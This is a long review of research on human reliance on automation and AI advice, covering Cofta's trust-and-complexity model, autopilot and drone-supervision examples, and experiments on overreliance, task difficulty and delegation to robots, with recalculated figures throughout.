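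Researchers could tell these cases apart by asking people what they think of the machine and then reducing their workload. If people rate the machine poorly and take the work back as soon as they can, they were relying on it under pressure without trusting it.

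## How can too much complexity make a poor choice of trustee look reasonable?

A supervisor who leaves a drone alone because she has no time to watch it may be choosing sensibly even if she thinks badly of it. Cofta (2019), in *Trust, choice, and self-preservation*, models such choices mathematically. The model starts from Luhmann's idea that trust reduces complexity, and it gives the conditions under which someone near the limit of the complexity she can handle does better with a poor trustee than with none. It is a model of reliance, in the terms used so far, because Cofta counts any act of dependence as trust if the trustee can let the trustor down, whatever she privately thinks. He therefore sets aside the question of whether she trusts or is merely resigned, since she could always refuse and take the consequences.

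### The model

Cofta's trustor has a load *c*, the effort of keeping up with everything that needs a response from her. This load is closer to workload than to Wood's counts of acts and cues. Her capacity is 1, so a load of 0.7 takes up 70 per cent of it. Her risk of failing to respond in time is *r*(*c*), which Cofta assumes rises slowly while she has capacity to spare, then faster, and reaches 1 when she has none left.

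She can hand over an amount of work *e*, but dealing with the trustee adds an overhead *i*. If the trustee does the work, her load becomes *c* − *e* + *i*. If the trustee fails, she has all her original work and the overhead too, so her load becomes *c* + *i*. With *t* for the trustee's trustworthiness, which is the chance she gives it of handling the work, her risk is

risk of trusting = *t* · *r*(*c* − *e* + *i*) + (1 − *t*) · *r*(*c* + *i*).

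She works this out for each possible trustee, compares the results with *r*(*c*), her risk if she trusts nobody, and chooses the option with the lowest risk. Cofta sets no minimum level of trustworthiness.

Cofta draws an example risk curve but gives no equation for it. The curve *r* = *c*³ reproduces his figures to about 0.01, except for one that needs a correction. Suppose the supervisor is at a load of 0.7 and a drone could take over 0.25 of it, with an overhead of 0.1 and a trustworthiness of 0.8. If she works alone, her risk is 0.7³ = 0.34. If she uses the drone and it succeeds, her load falls to 0.55 and her risk to 0.17. If it fails, her load rises to 0.8 and her risk to 0.51. Her risk with the drone is therefore 0.8 × 0.17 + 0.2 × 0.51 = 0.24, which is lower than 0.34, so she relies on it.

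### Cofta's cases

Cofta works through examples at three loads. The last column of the table gives his results, recalculated using *r* = *c*³ and capping probabilities at 1.

| Load *c* | Work handed over *e* | Option | Overhead *i* | Trustworthiness *t* | Cofta's risk | Recalculated risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | – | Nobody | – | – | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | First trustee | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
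| 0.3 | 0.1 | Second trustee | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0.7 | – | Nobody | – | – | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| 0.7 | 0.25 | First trustee | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| 0.7 | 0.25 | Second trustee | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| 0.9 | – | Nobody | – | – | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 0.9 | 0.25 | First trustee | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0.9 | 0.25 | Second trustee | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.75 | 0.69 |

At a load of 0.3 the trustor trusts nobody, which Cofta attributes to her being comfortable. But in this example the overhead equals the work handed over, so even a perfect trustee would leave her no better off. A fairer test of load keeps *e* at 0.25 and *i* at 0.1 and offers her a trustee with a *t* of 0.6. At a load of 0.3 she refuses because trusting would raise her risk, though by less than 0.001. At 0.7 she accepts because trusting lowers her risk from 0.34 to 0.30. So with this curve, a heavier load does make her less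 choosy.

At 0.9 she picks the less trustworthy of two trustees because it is easier for her to deal with. Cofta's figure of 0.75 for the more trustworthy one can't be right, because if that trustee fails, her load is 1.1, and 1.1³ gives a probability of 1.33. Capping that probability at 1 changes the figure to 0.69 and leaves her choice the same. It also makes the more trustworthy trustee slightly better than having no trustee, rather than slightly worse as in Cofta's version.

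In the valley, the supervisor might have to choose between two flight modes. One needs a single tap and gets through the woods seven times in ten. The other gets through eight times in ten, but the supervisor has to draw a corridor on the map and confirm each turn. Someone who compares only the success rates would think a supervisor who chose the first mode was careless.

Cofta remarks that such choices are more common when the trustor has little capacity left, but his example doesn't show this. With the same two trustees, she would also choose the less trustworthy one at a load of 0.7 (0.27 against 0.37) and at 0.3 (0.02 against 0.04), so its low overhead explains the choice rather than her load. Load can reverse the ranking with other numbers. If the better trustee had a trustworthiness of 0.9 and an overhead of 0.15, she would prefer it at loads of 0.3, 0.7, 0.9 and 0.95 and switch to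 the worse one only at full capacity, so load would change her choice only within a narrow range.

In another case, Cofta gives the trustor a second trustee. Her load is 0.7, and she hands over 0.3. The first trustee has a trustworthiness of 0.8 and the second 0.7, and each adds an overhead of 0.1. Her risk is 0.20 with the first alone, and 0.17 if she can turn to the second when the first fails. (The 0.17 follows from *r* = *c*³ if she still carries the first trustee's overhead while dealing with the second.) A supervisor with a spare drone can therefore reasonably risk using one she has doubts about.

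### The cost of handing work over

Overhead can matter as much as trustworthiness, and one experiment gives an idea of its size. *Modeling Strategic Behavior in Human-Automation Interaction* (Kirlik, 1991) analysed a simulation in which one person flew a scout helicopter and commanded four others by typing instructions. An autopilot could fly the scout, but only at up to 75 per cent of full speed and with higher fuel use. Its designers expected people to fly by hand, switch the autopilot on whenever they had to type, and take the controls back afterwards.

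None of the five people who flew alone did this. Two left the autopilot on almost all the time, one hardly used it, and two switched it on and off for reasons unrelated to typing. Setting it up took 5 to 10 seconds and a typing session lasted 5 to 15, so setup took anywhere from one-third to two times as long as the autopilot would be in use.

Kirlik then calculated the best policy for different set-up times. In one example, the person flies 40 per cent better than the autopilot and delaying a message does no harm. If set-up takes one second, she should switch the autopilot on for every message. If it takes more than seven seconds, she should never use it, and her overall performance is about 15 per cent lower. When delaying messages does a lot of harm, switching back and forth is worthwhile only if set-up takes a second or less. Otherwise the best policy is nearly always to fly entirely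 by hand or entirely on autopilot. Kirlik concluded that the three who stuck to one mode may have been acting appropriately. Five people is a very small sample, and he built the model after seeing what they did, so it explains their behaviour but did not predict it.

Cofta's formula subtracts the work handed over and adds the overhead as if both happened at once, but Kirlik's pilots had to set the machine up before it relieved them of any work. A supervisor at a load of 0.95 who needs another 0.1 to brief a drone exceeds her capacity while briefing it. She may then keep flying by hand because she is too busy to delegate, which is the opposite of what Cofta's model predicts. Or she may have left the drone on autopilot since the morning, letting it fly even the stretches where she flies better.

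### How trustworthy does the trustee have to be?

Cofta's formula also implies a lowest acceptable level of trustworthiness, though he does not work it out and the figures below are not his. She should rely on the trustee if the risk of trusting is below *r*(*c*). Solving that for *t* gives a threshold of

*t*<sub>min</sub> = [*r*(*c* + *i*) − *r*(*c*)] / [*r*(*c* + *i*) − *r*(*c* − *e* + *i*)].

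The numerator is how much worse off she is if the trustee fails than if she had trusted nobody. The denominator is how much better off she is if the trustee succeeds than if it fails. If a failure would hardly hurt her and a success would help a lot, she can accept a trustee that seldom succeeds.

The table gives the threshold for *e* = 0.25 and *i* = 0.1. It includes the cube and two other curves, which also satisfy Cofta's assumptions because they rise at an increasing rate and reach 1 at capacity. All three curves stay at 1 beyond capacity.

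| Load *c* | *r* = *c*³ | *r* = exp(5(*c* − 1)) | *r* = exp(5(*c*² − 1)) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| 0.9 | 0.47 | 0.55 | 0.69 |
| 0.95 | 0.29 | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the cube, the supervisor becomes less choosy as her load rises. At a load of 0.3 she wants a drone that succeeds at least 61 per cent of the time, but at 0.9 she accepts 47 per cent. With the second curve, her standard stays level up to 0.9. With the third, she becomes choosier, because the overhead of a failed attempt does more harm as she nears her limit. Cofta says that trustors with a high load are generally less choosy. His stated assumptions don't imply this, and for moderate loads, whether it is true depends on a curve that nobody has measured.

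The three columns agree only near capacity, where the cap makes the threshold fall to zero. Without the cap, the threshold for the cube would be 0.47 at a load of 0.95 and 0.46 at full load, almost the same as at 0.9. With the cap, someone at full capacity is certain to fail, so trusting a drone can't leave her worse off, even if it succeeds only one time in a hundred.

eCampusOntario's *On Complexity*, a textbook chapter about models of trust, cites Cofta's work in support of the view that complexity makes trust necessary. The formula supports a narrower claim. A load near capacity lowers the standard a trustee has to meet, provided that the trustee takes away more work than it costs to deal with. If it doesn't, no load is high enough to justify relying on it.

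### When the machine gets worse as well

Cofta keeps *t* constant in his examples for simplicity, although he allows it to depend on things such as the amount of work handed over. Outdoors, *t* would often fall just as the supervisor's load rises, because wind and rain give her more to attend to and also make the drone more likely to hit a branch.

Suppose the drone succeeds 80 per cent of the time on a calm morning, when her load is 0.3, and 40 per cent of the time in the storm, when her load is 0.95. With *r* = *c*³ she relies on it both times, since 0.8 is above the threshold of 0.61 and 0.4 is above the threshold of 0.29. In the storm her risk is 0.4 × 0.51 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.80 with the drone and 0.86 without it, so relying on it is her better option even though she knows it will probably fail. At a load of 0.7 or 0.9 she would have refused a drone that succeeds 40 per cent of the time.

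The drone has become half as reliable, but an observer who recorded only her actions would see no change in her behavior and might conclude that she hadn't noticed.

This result also depends on the curve. With the third one the threshold at 0.95 is 0.46, and she would fly the drone herself.

### Where is the mistake?

By the payoff test, the supervisor in the storm decides correctly. She has an accurate view of the drone and picks the option with the lower risk. She makes neither an appraisal error, which is misjudging the options, nor an action error, which is knowingly choosing the one with the lowest expected outcome. *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse* (Beck, Dzindolet and Pierce, 2002) includes both in its classification of the errors people make when deciding whether to use automation.

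Her decision is unwise only because of her load, so it matters how the load arose. Suppose her load was 0.7 when her employer asked her to take on another 0.25 of work. If she had declined, her risk would have stayed at 0.34. Because she accepted, her risk is 0.86 alone or 0.80 with the unreliable drone. Choosing the drone changes her risk by about 0.05, while accepting the work changed it by 0.46, roughly nine times as much. An accident investigator who examined only her decision about the drone would find nothing wrong with it.

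Load can also build up even when each decision to delegate is sensible. Cofta points out that people may already have delegated far more in total than they could handle themselves. But each trustee still leaves the supervisor with some overhead. If that overhead is 0.1 of her capacity, ten trustees would use all of it, even if every one did its work perfectly. Four drones would take up 0.4 before she had done anything else.

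Abbass and colleagues hold that people trust more as complexity increases, and Cofta's model is probably the best available explanation of how that could lead to unwise reliance. In the model, the supervisor's alternatives get worse until a bad trustee is the best one left, even if she judges the machine correctly and isn't too tired to reason well. If so, training her to judge drones better would help very little, while limiting her workload could help a great deal. US regulations once set such a limit. According to ASSURE (2021), a research alliance for drone safety, they prohibited one person from operating several drones at once in commercial and public safety work at that time. Under that rule, a supervisor could not have faced a choice about which of four drones to neglect.

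A supervisor can become overloaded without anyone having made a mistake earlier. A storm can make work that was manageable an hour before too much for her, with no warning that anybody could have acted on. Declining work also has a downside that Cofta's model leaves out, since the model counts only the trustor's own risk of failing. If she turns down the fourth drone, nobody searches the wooded slope. Accepting the drone may be right if there are probably people on the slope and no one else can look for them. Calling the earlier decision a mistake requires knowing what the extra work was worth and who could have refused it.

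### What the model leaves out

When the trustee is a machine, the model's most questionable assumption is that failure is all or nothing. If a trustee fails, the trustor gets her work back and bears the overhead, but suffers no other damage. A drone that fails may hit a power line. Suppose each failure adds 0.1 more to her load because she has to deal with the consequences. At a load of 0.7 (still with the cube), the threshold rises from 0.49 to 0.69. At 0.95 it stays at 0.29, because her risk after a failure is already 1. So in the model, she ignores the damage a bad machine could do just when she is most inclined to use one. That fits Cofta's premise that the trustor's own survival is at stake and nothing could be worse than losing it. But a supervisor who answers a radio call late has also failed, and she has good reason to prefer that to a drone hitting a power line.

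In the model, she also knows the value of *t* without any effort. In practice, judging a drone's chances takes attention, and comparing several drones takes more. If she skips the comparison when she is busy, she may pick a trustee that she would reject if she used the formula with the correct *t*. At a load of 0.9, a drone that she believes succeeds half the time seems worth using, because her risk is 0.71 with it and 0.73 alone. If it really succeeds three times in ten, her risk with it is 0.83, which is higher than if she worked alone.

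Cofta presents the single measure of complexity as an advantage because it makes the model easier to test. Other researchers think the decision involves more than that. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues, 2001) includes social and motivational processes as well as cognitive ones. In an influential 1997 paper on how people use and misuse automation, Parasuraman and Riley list trust, workload and risk as influences. They warn that these interact, and that people differ so much that it is hard to predict who will use a machine. Two supervisors with the same load could have quite different curves.

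The right-hand end of the curve is better supported than the rest. The National Academies' *Flight to the Future* (1997), a study of air traffic control, cites considerable evidence that people under a high workload can become prone to errors or break down. It adds that the whole range of workload needs attention, including the low end. Young (2021), in *In search of the redline*, reviews work on underload, where people have too little to do, and describes the points at which underload and overload begin as elusive. If having too little to do also causes failures, the true curve falls before it rises, and an idle supervisor could lower her risk by taking work back from a machine. Cofta's curve rules this out because it always rises. And if nobody can say where overload begins, we can't tell whether the supervisor is at 0.9, where her standards may be normal, or at 0.98, where they have collapsed.

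Cofta did not run an experiment, and he acknowledges that the risk function still needs empirical testing. He suggests measuring load by how long people take to respond, or by asking them how far they feel unable to cope. An experiment could give people a machine whose accuracy they know, vary how much other work they have, and find the lowest accuracy at which they still hand the task over. With the cube, that accuracy should fall steadily as the other work increases. With the other two curves, it should hold steady or rise, then drop sharply near the point where people can no longer keep up. An experiment with only a light and a moderate load would miss the drop.

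## Do people rely more on a machine's advice when the decision is harder?

Experiments on advice test part of Cofta's claim that people near the limit of what they can handle will settle for a worse machine. A machine recommends an answer, a person accepts or rejects it, and researchers compare the person's choices on easy and hard decisions. The person always makes the final decision, so the results may not apply when people hand over a whole task.

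*Transparent systems, opaque results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025) describes two opposing effects of difficulty. A person who finds a decision hard doubts her own judgement and relies more on the machine. She may do this even when she would judge better alone, which Wickens and an earlier co-author compared to hanging on to a "concrete life preserver". But a decision that is hard for her is often hard for the machine too, so the machine makes more mistakes. If she notices them, she trusts it less and may stop following its advice.

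Even when people notice a difference in a machine's reliability, their behaviour may change less than their opinion of it. Pharmer and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Patton and Wickens in which differences in a machine's reliability affected people's trust more than twice as strongly as they affected how much people depended on it.

### When more reliance is the right response

Suppose the supervisor in the valley is checking photographs for stranded walkers, and software gives its own yes or no for each one. On clear photographs, she is right 90 per cent of the time and the software 85 per cent. On misty ones, she is right 55 per cent of the time and the software 65 per cent. Assume their mistakes are independent, and that missing a walker is as bad as raising a false alarm.

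When she and the software disagree, exactly one of them is right. On clear photographs, she is right and the software wrong in 0.90 × 0.15 = 13.5 per cent of cases, while the software is right and she is wrong in 0.10 × 0.85 = 8.5 per cent, so she should keep her own answer. In mist, the figures are 0.55 × 0.35 = 19.25 per cent for her and 0.45 × 0.65 = 29.25 per cent for the software, so she should take the software's answer.

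| | Clear photographs | Misty photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor right, alone | 90% | 55% |
| Software right, alone | 85% | 65% |
| The two disagree | 22% | 48.5% |
| Software right when they disagree | 39% | 60% |
| Better policy when they disagree | Keep her answer | Take the software's |
| Accuracy under that policy | 90% | 65% |

Mist makes the software less accurate, but it reduces her own accuracy more, so she should switch from never deferring to the software to always deferring to it. If she kept ignoring it in mist, she would get 10 fewer answers right in every 100. If mist instead cut the software's accuracy to 50 per cent, she should keep trusting her own eyes.

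The example also shows a problem with grading reliance by its results. When the supervisor defers to the software in mist, she gives up a right answer for a wrong one on about 19 photographs in 100. A researcher who grades by outcome will record those 19 cases as overreliance, and none on the clear photographs, although the supervisor followed the better policy in both conditions. A rise in recorded overreliance on hard decisions therefore does not by itself show that people are deciding badly. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* observes that researchers often leave out difficulty when they measure appropriate reliance, and warns that one measure may not suit tasks of differing complexity.

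The amount people overrely on AI can also be a poor measure of how much they lose by it. In *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026), a computer simulation of people using AI advice, overreliance rose from about 0.02 on easy tasks to 0.38 on hard ones. On hard tasks, simulated users of a poor AI overrelied more than users of a good one (0.280 against 0.119), but the loss from their reliance errors was smaller (0.167 against 0.441). Users of the poor AI lost less by following it because they would also have done badly alone. These results follow from the model's assumptions about people, so they illustrate how overreliance and loss can differ but don't show how people actually behave.

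### Harder decisions with equally good advice

If the machine's accuracy stays the same while the decisions get harder, any change in reliance must come from the person. Zhang, Ketenci Argin and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring the Effect of Mental Workload and Explanations on Appropriate AI Reliance*, ran such a test using photographs of things like boats and birds, degraded with visual noise. They recruited 45 people and analysed data from 34. For each of 240 images, participants picked one of four labels within six seconds, saw the AI's label, then picked again. The images had three levels of difficulty, and the AI was right on 64 of the 80 images at each level.

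An image that is easy for one person may be hard for another, so the researchers estimated each participant's mental workload rather than relying on their own ratings of difficulty. They recorded electrical activity from the participant's scalp (EEG) and used it to classify each decision as low or high workload. For images rated easy or hard in advance, the classification matched the rating 79 per cent of the time.

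On low-workload decisions, participants alone were slightly more accurate than the AI, and their final answers were more accurate than either alone. On high-workload decisions, they were much less accurate than the AI, and the odds that they would correctly reject its wrong advice fell to about a tenth of what they were under low workload (odds ratio 0.10, 95 per cent confidence interval 0.03 to 0.21). They were no better at accepting right advice when their own first answer was wrong. Half of the images came with a heat map showing which parts the AI had used, but this made no significant difference.

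Some of the increase in overreliance comes from how Zhang and colleagues counted it. When a participant and the AI started with different wrong answers, the researchers counted switching to the AI's answer as overreliance, even though the switch didn't reduce accuracy. If the participant kept her own answer, they left the case out of the calculation. These cases can therefore only raise the measured overreliance, and they are more common on hard images because first answers are wrong more often there.

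The accuracy figures avoid this problem, and they suggest instead that participants relied on the AI too little on high-workload decisions, judged by expected accuracy. The AI was right about 80 per cent of the time on these decisions, and participants who had its advice were right less often. They accepted a lot of bad advice, but they also rejected so much good advice that they would have done better to accept every label unread.

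Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested much simpler decisions in *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*. They ran two experiments with 36 students each, who had two seconds to say whether a shape was closer to a circle or an ellipse. Some shapes were near the boundary and hard to classify. On many trials, an on-screen avatar suggested an answer. One avatar was right 82 per cent of the time and another only 50 per cent, and the students received feedback after every trial.

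In the first experiment, students were 8 percentage points more accurate after a correct suggestion than after a wrong one on hard shapes, and 4 points more accurate on easy ones. In the second, the difference was significant only on hard shapes. Students therefore relied more on the suggestions when the decision was hard, though not necessarily too much. The reliable avatar helped them on hard shapes in the second experiment but made no significant difference on easy ones. Part of the contrast may be a ceiling effect, because a student who is nearly always right on easy shapes gains little from a correct suggestion.

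The first experiment may also understate overreliance. The researchers excluded four students who were right less than half the time when the reliable avatar gave wrong advice about hard shapes. They took this as a sign that those students weren't engaged, but people who rely heavily on a reliable machine would get the same scores.

### Harder decisions with worse advice

Outside the laboratory, cases that are hard for people are often hard for the machine too. In *Guided By AI* (2024), two groups explored data on a visual display with suggestions from an AI. One group had an easy task and the other a hard one. The AI was less accurate on the hard task, but people still used its suggestions more (57 per cent against 50 per cent), a small but significant difference. People's doubts about their own ability seem to have outweighed any loss of trust in the AI.

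Neither group showed much sign of overreliance. About 3 per cent of the suggestions people accepted on the hard task were irrelevant, compared with 1.5 per cent on the easy one. This difference doesn't show that people on the hard task were less careful, since a less accurate AI offers more irrelevant suggestions.

Pharmer and colleagues expected a similar result but found the opposite. In their second experiment, 56 psychology students steered a ship on a screen to avoid a collision, while an aid called Caskade recommended turning left or right. A problem was hard when both turns would leave the ships about equally far apart. The researchers made Caskade err more often on the hard problems, as a real system probably would.

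| Difficulty | Number of problems | Caskade wrong | Students followed its advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 9 | 0% | 80.6% |
| Medium | 11 | 27% | 73.4% |
| Hard | 12 | 41% | 64.3% |

After each problem, the students saw a score for safety, efficiency and obedience to the rules of navigation. Pharmer and colleagues infer that students learned from these scores that Caskade was less reliable on hard problems, so they trusted and followed it less. They also suggest that students may have overestimated their own ability on these problems. However, the researchers measured trust only once, at the end, so the experiment can't show that trust was lower on the hard problems than on the easy ones.

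Students may also have followed less advice on hard problems because more of it was wrong. Across all the problems, they followed about 75 per cent of Caskade's right recommendations and 57 per cent of its wrong ones, so a higher share of wrong recommendations would have lowered the overall rate even if difficulty had no effect on how they treated good advice. But they also became warier of good advice. Judging by the averages, they followed about 81 per cent of right recommendations on easy problems and about 72 per cent on the rest.

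The students' wariness did not clearly help them. On the problems where Caskade gave the wrong advice, students who followed it passed 56 to 58 pixels from the other ship, while those who rejected it passed at about 21. Advice could count as wrong on grounds of safety, efficiency or the navigation rules, which may explain why following it was not dangerous. Still, it is hard to call it good judgement to reject advice that would have kept them further from a collision.

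Half of the students also saw a confidence figure for each of Caskade's recommendations, which was lower for harder problems. These students followed its advice about as often as the others did. The figures were not very informative, since they were 65 to 69 per cent on hard problems, where Caskade was right 59 per cent of the time, and 75 to 80 per cent on easy ones, where it was always right.

### More information and less certainty

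Two experiments on trip planning come closer to testing complexity rather than difficulty. In *Dealing with Uncertainty*, Salimzadeh, He and Gadiraju (2024) had 258 people plan trips with optional advice from an AI, and varied how much information the task contained and how predictable its outcome was. People relied more on the AI when the task was complex and uncertain, but less of their reliance was appropriate. Their trust in the AI did not change.

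This is the best support so far for the view that complexity increases reliance without increasing trust. It also fits Gao and Lee's model, if the complex trips lowered people's self-confidence. The drop in appropriate reliance is harder to interpret. If people planned the complex trips much worse than the AI did, relying on it more was sensible even if they accepted more of its mistakes.

Salimzadeh and Gadiraju (2024), in *When in Doubt!*, gave a similar task to 256 people working in pairs. Each pair had to find the most efficient of ten routes for each of three trips. The simpler version had four constraints, such as fare and travel time, and the complex one had eight, including weather and traffic. In the uncertain version, some constraints were given as ranges or probabilities instead of exact values. Each person chose a route alone, then discussed it with their partner. The AI then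 recommended a route, and the pair made a final choice. The AI was right on two of the three trips in every version.

| Version | First answers right | Final answers right | Final answers matching the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low complexity | 76% | 79% | 56% |
| High complexity | 55% | 62% | 51% |
| Low uncertainty | 87% | 91% | 65% |
| High uncertainty | 45% | 51% | 43% |

According to the abstract, both complexity and uncertainty increased disagreement with the AI. The results support this only for uncertainty, where the difference was large and clear. The difference for complexity, between 56 and 51 per cent, was not statistically significant (*p* = .06).

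People can agree with an AI less without relying on it less, because some of their first answers already match its advice. With low uncertainty, first answers would match a correct AI on about 0.87 × 0.67 = 58 per cent of trips, and with high uncertainty on about 0.45 × 0.67 = 30 per cent. (This ignores the few trips on which a person and the AI pick the same wrong route, and assumes that people were right equally often whether or not the AI was.) From those starting points, agreement rose by about 7 points with low uncertainty and 13 with high uncertainty. The same calculation gives about 5 points on simple trips and 14 on complex ones. So the pairs may have moved further towards the AI when the trip was hard, even though they ended up agreeing with it less. The estimate is rough, and some of the movement could have come from talking to a partner.

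By the payoff test, the pairs still relied on the AI too little when the trips were uncertain. They were right 51 per cent of the time, but would have been right 67 per cent of the time had they accepted every recommendation. With exact information they were right 91 per cent of the time, so they did well to decide for themselves. This resembles the case of the supervisor's photographs, except that the pairs didn't defer enough when the decision became hard.

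### Self-doubt and bad advice

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) measured how confident people were before they received advice, but did not vary difficulty. In the first of two experiments, 135 people took part in a simulation of drone strikes. They saw eight pictures for about two-thirds of a second each, every one marked with a symbol for enemies or for civilians. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to say which symbol it had carried. A humanoid robot, either life-size or projected on a screen, agreed or disagreed at random. The participant then answered again and decided whether to fire a missile.

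The participants did not know the advice was random. The robot told them it could process images but might be wrong, and they never learned whether any answer was correct. The researchers reminded them that errors could kill children, and most reported taking the task seriously.

When the robot disagreed, participants changed their answer 58 per cent of the time. Their first answers were right on 72 per cent of trials, but their final answers after a disagreement were right on only 54 per cent. If their first answers were as accurate on these trials as on the others, they changed about 53 per cent of their right answers and 72 per cent of their wrong ones. They had some sense of when they were wrong, but far too little to offset the bad advice. This was overreliance by any definition, because they would have done better to ignore the robot. They misjudged the robot, and would not have changed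 their answers on its advice if they had viewed it accurately.

Participants who changed their answer had started with an average confidence of 49 out of 100, compared with 66 for those who kept theirs. That fits the idea that self-doubt makes people lean on a machine. Their confidence did not rise after they changed their answer (it averaged 48), so the robot hadn't convinced them. Holbrook and colleagues also found that people who thought the robot was intelligent changed their answers more often, which suggests they weren't just being polite. In the second experiment, which varied how human the robot seemed, people again changed their answers most of the time when the robot disagreed with them.

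People do not always follow a machine's advice as much as they should, even when a decision is hard. In *Supporting detection of hostile intentions* (Patton, Wickens and colleagues, 2023), 126 people tried to work out which of six ships on a screen was hunting or shadowing theirs. Earlier participants had picked the right ship about half the time without help. This time, a much more accurate aid highlighted the most likely ship. People often accepted its choice and became faster and more accurate, but they still did less well than they could have by following it more often.

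*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment on AI advice that combines several kinds of data, such as text and images. People overrode the AI on 30.5 per cent of trials, and they rejected good advice about twice as often as bad (20.8 per cent of all trials against 9.7 per cent). The experiment did not vary difficulty. But if people generally start out relying too little on a good machine, self-doubt on harder decisions could bring them closer to the right amount.

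### Do visible mistakes decide which effect wins?

Experiments only partly support the prediction that people rely more on a machine's advice for harder decisions when they can't see its mistakes, and less when they can. This pattern would follow if self-doubt raises reliance and visible mistakes lower it.

| Experiment | Machine's accuracy | Outcomes shown? | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, photographs | 80% at every level | No | Accepted more wrong advice on hard images, but relied too little overall |
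| Zhang and colleagues, shapes | 82% or 50%, by avatar | After each trial | Let advice affect hard decisions more |
| Pharmer and colleagues, ships | 100% on easy problems, 59% on hard | Score after each trial | Followed advice less on hard problems |
| Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, trips in pairs | 67% in every version | No | Agreed less on uncertain trips, and relied too little on them |
| Holbrook and colleagues, strikes | Random | No | Relied too much; difficulty not varied |

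The students who classified shapes received feedback throughout, but suggestions still influenced them more on hard shapes. In the ship experiment, feedback was associated with less reliance. The most likely reason for the difference is that Caskade made most of its mistakes on the hard problems, while each avatar was about equally reliable on easy and hard shapes. If so, feedback would lower reliance on hard decisions only where the machine is worse at them. This is only a guess based on two experiments with very different tasks. A better test would give the same hard decisions and the same advice to two groups and show the outcomes to only one of them.

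Feedback may also fail to help if people can't connect a mistake to the machine that made it. When the students met the two avatars in separate sessions, they learned to disregard the one that was right only half the time, and its suggestions had no significant effect on their accuracy. When the avatars appeared in random order, the difference between them mattered less. The researchers suggest that students stopped tracking each avatar's record and judged each suggestion on its own. A supervisor who receives advice from several drones at once may have the same problem.

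People may also forgive a machine's mistakes more readily when the decision is hard. Zhang and colleagues, in the study with photographs, cite work by Papenmeier and others in which an AI's errors on difficult, ambiguous decisions lowered people's view of its accuracy less than errors on easy ones did. The supervisor might therefore keep more trust in software that overlooks walkers in mist, where she could have missed them too, than in software that overlooks the same number in an open field.

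## Do people give robots fewer tasks as the tasks get more complex?

A person who takes advice from a machine sees its answer before deciding and can reject it, as the supervisor can when software marks a possible walker in a photograph. In delegation, a person either hands over a whole task or keeps it, and has to choose before the machine has done anything. When the supervisor lets a drone search the wooded slope alone, she has only her opinion of the drone to go on, and she may discover a mistake too late to correct it. People usually want advice because they are unsure of the answer, whereas people who could delegate a task often believe they could do it safely themselves, though it would take more time and effort.

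Most experiments on delegation have found either that people delegate slightly less to machines when tasks are harder or that difficulty makes no difference. In several of the advice experiments, however, people relied more on a machine when the decision was hard.

### Robots that deliver medicine

In *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery*, Mangalindan, Kandikonda and colleagues (2025) had people manage deliveries in a simulated hospital. They recruited 19 people online and analysed data from 16, excluding three who did not seem to take the task seriously. Each person completed 60 trials. In each trial, a robot offered to deliver medicine, and the screen showed whether it had to go to one room (low complexity) or several (high complexity). The participant either sent the robot off alone or steered it by remote control, then counted coloured shapes as a stand-in for sorting pills.

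Participants earned 50 points when the robot made a delivery on its own and lost 100 when it failed, while steering it by hand earned them 30. The robot succeeded 75 per cent of the time at both levels of complexity. After a failure, it sent the participant one of four messages: a short explanation, a long explanation, an apology with a promise to do better, or a denial that it had made a mistake.

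The researchers could observe each choice but not the trust behind it, so they used a model in which trust is a hidden state, either high or low. A person's trust and the complexity of the delivery determine the probability that she sends the robot alone. Her trust on the next trial depends on her trust on this one, what she chose, whether the robot succeeded, and which message she saw if it failed. To estimate these probabilities, the researchers used the Baum-Welch algorithm. It starts with guessed probabilities, calculates how likely each person was to be in each state on each trial, adjusts the probabilities to fit those results, and repeats until they barely change.

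| Estimated probability of sending the robot alone | One room | Several rooms |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| Low trust | 0.51 | 0.46 |

People delegated complex deliveries less often at both levels of trust. Mangalindan and colleagues note that this agrees with earlier findings, including their own work on robots that ask for help. But the differences are small, and the paper gives no margins of error for them. The 16 participants made 960 choices. If a quarter of those fell in each cell of the table, the 5-point gap at low trust would be about one standard error, which could easily be chance. The 9-point gap at high trust is less likely to be chance, but it is less certain than a simple calculation would suggest because choices by the same person are not independent.

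The hidden state seems to reflect trust. Participants rated their trust in the robot from 1 to 10 after every trial, and the model's estimates rose with their ratings. On the researchers' fitted curve, a rating of 3 corresponds to a 16 per cent chance of being in the high-trust state, and a rating of 7 to an 82 per cent chance.

In this model, one cautious choice can lower trust for many trials. A participant with high trust would steer a delivery herself only if it was complex, but after doing so she had an 86 per cent chance of low trust on the next trial. She could then regain high trust mainly by sending a robot alone and seeing it succeed, which restored her trust only 21 per cent of the time. Since people with low trust sent the robot about half the time and it succeeded three times in four, her chance of recovering was about 8 per cent per trial, an average wait of about a dozen trials.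 Complex deliveries would therefore also reduce how often people delegated simple ones. However, the model may exaggerate this effect, because it has only two trust states and someone who has just declined the robot's offer does not fit the high-trust state well.

### Was the caution justified?

Sending the robot alone earned an average of 0.75 × 50 − 0.25 × 100 = 12.5 points, and steering it earned 30. The robot would have had to succeed about 87 per cent of the time for sending it alone to be the better choice. A participant who knew the odds and cared only about points would have steered every delivery, simple or complex. Judged by points, people with high trust relied on the robot far too much, and their caution about complex deliveries brought them slightly closer to the best strategy.

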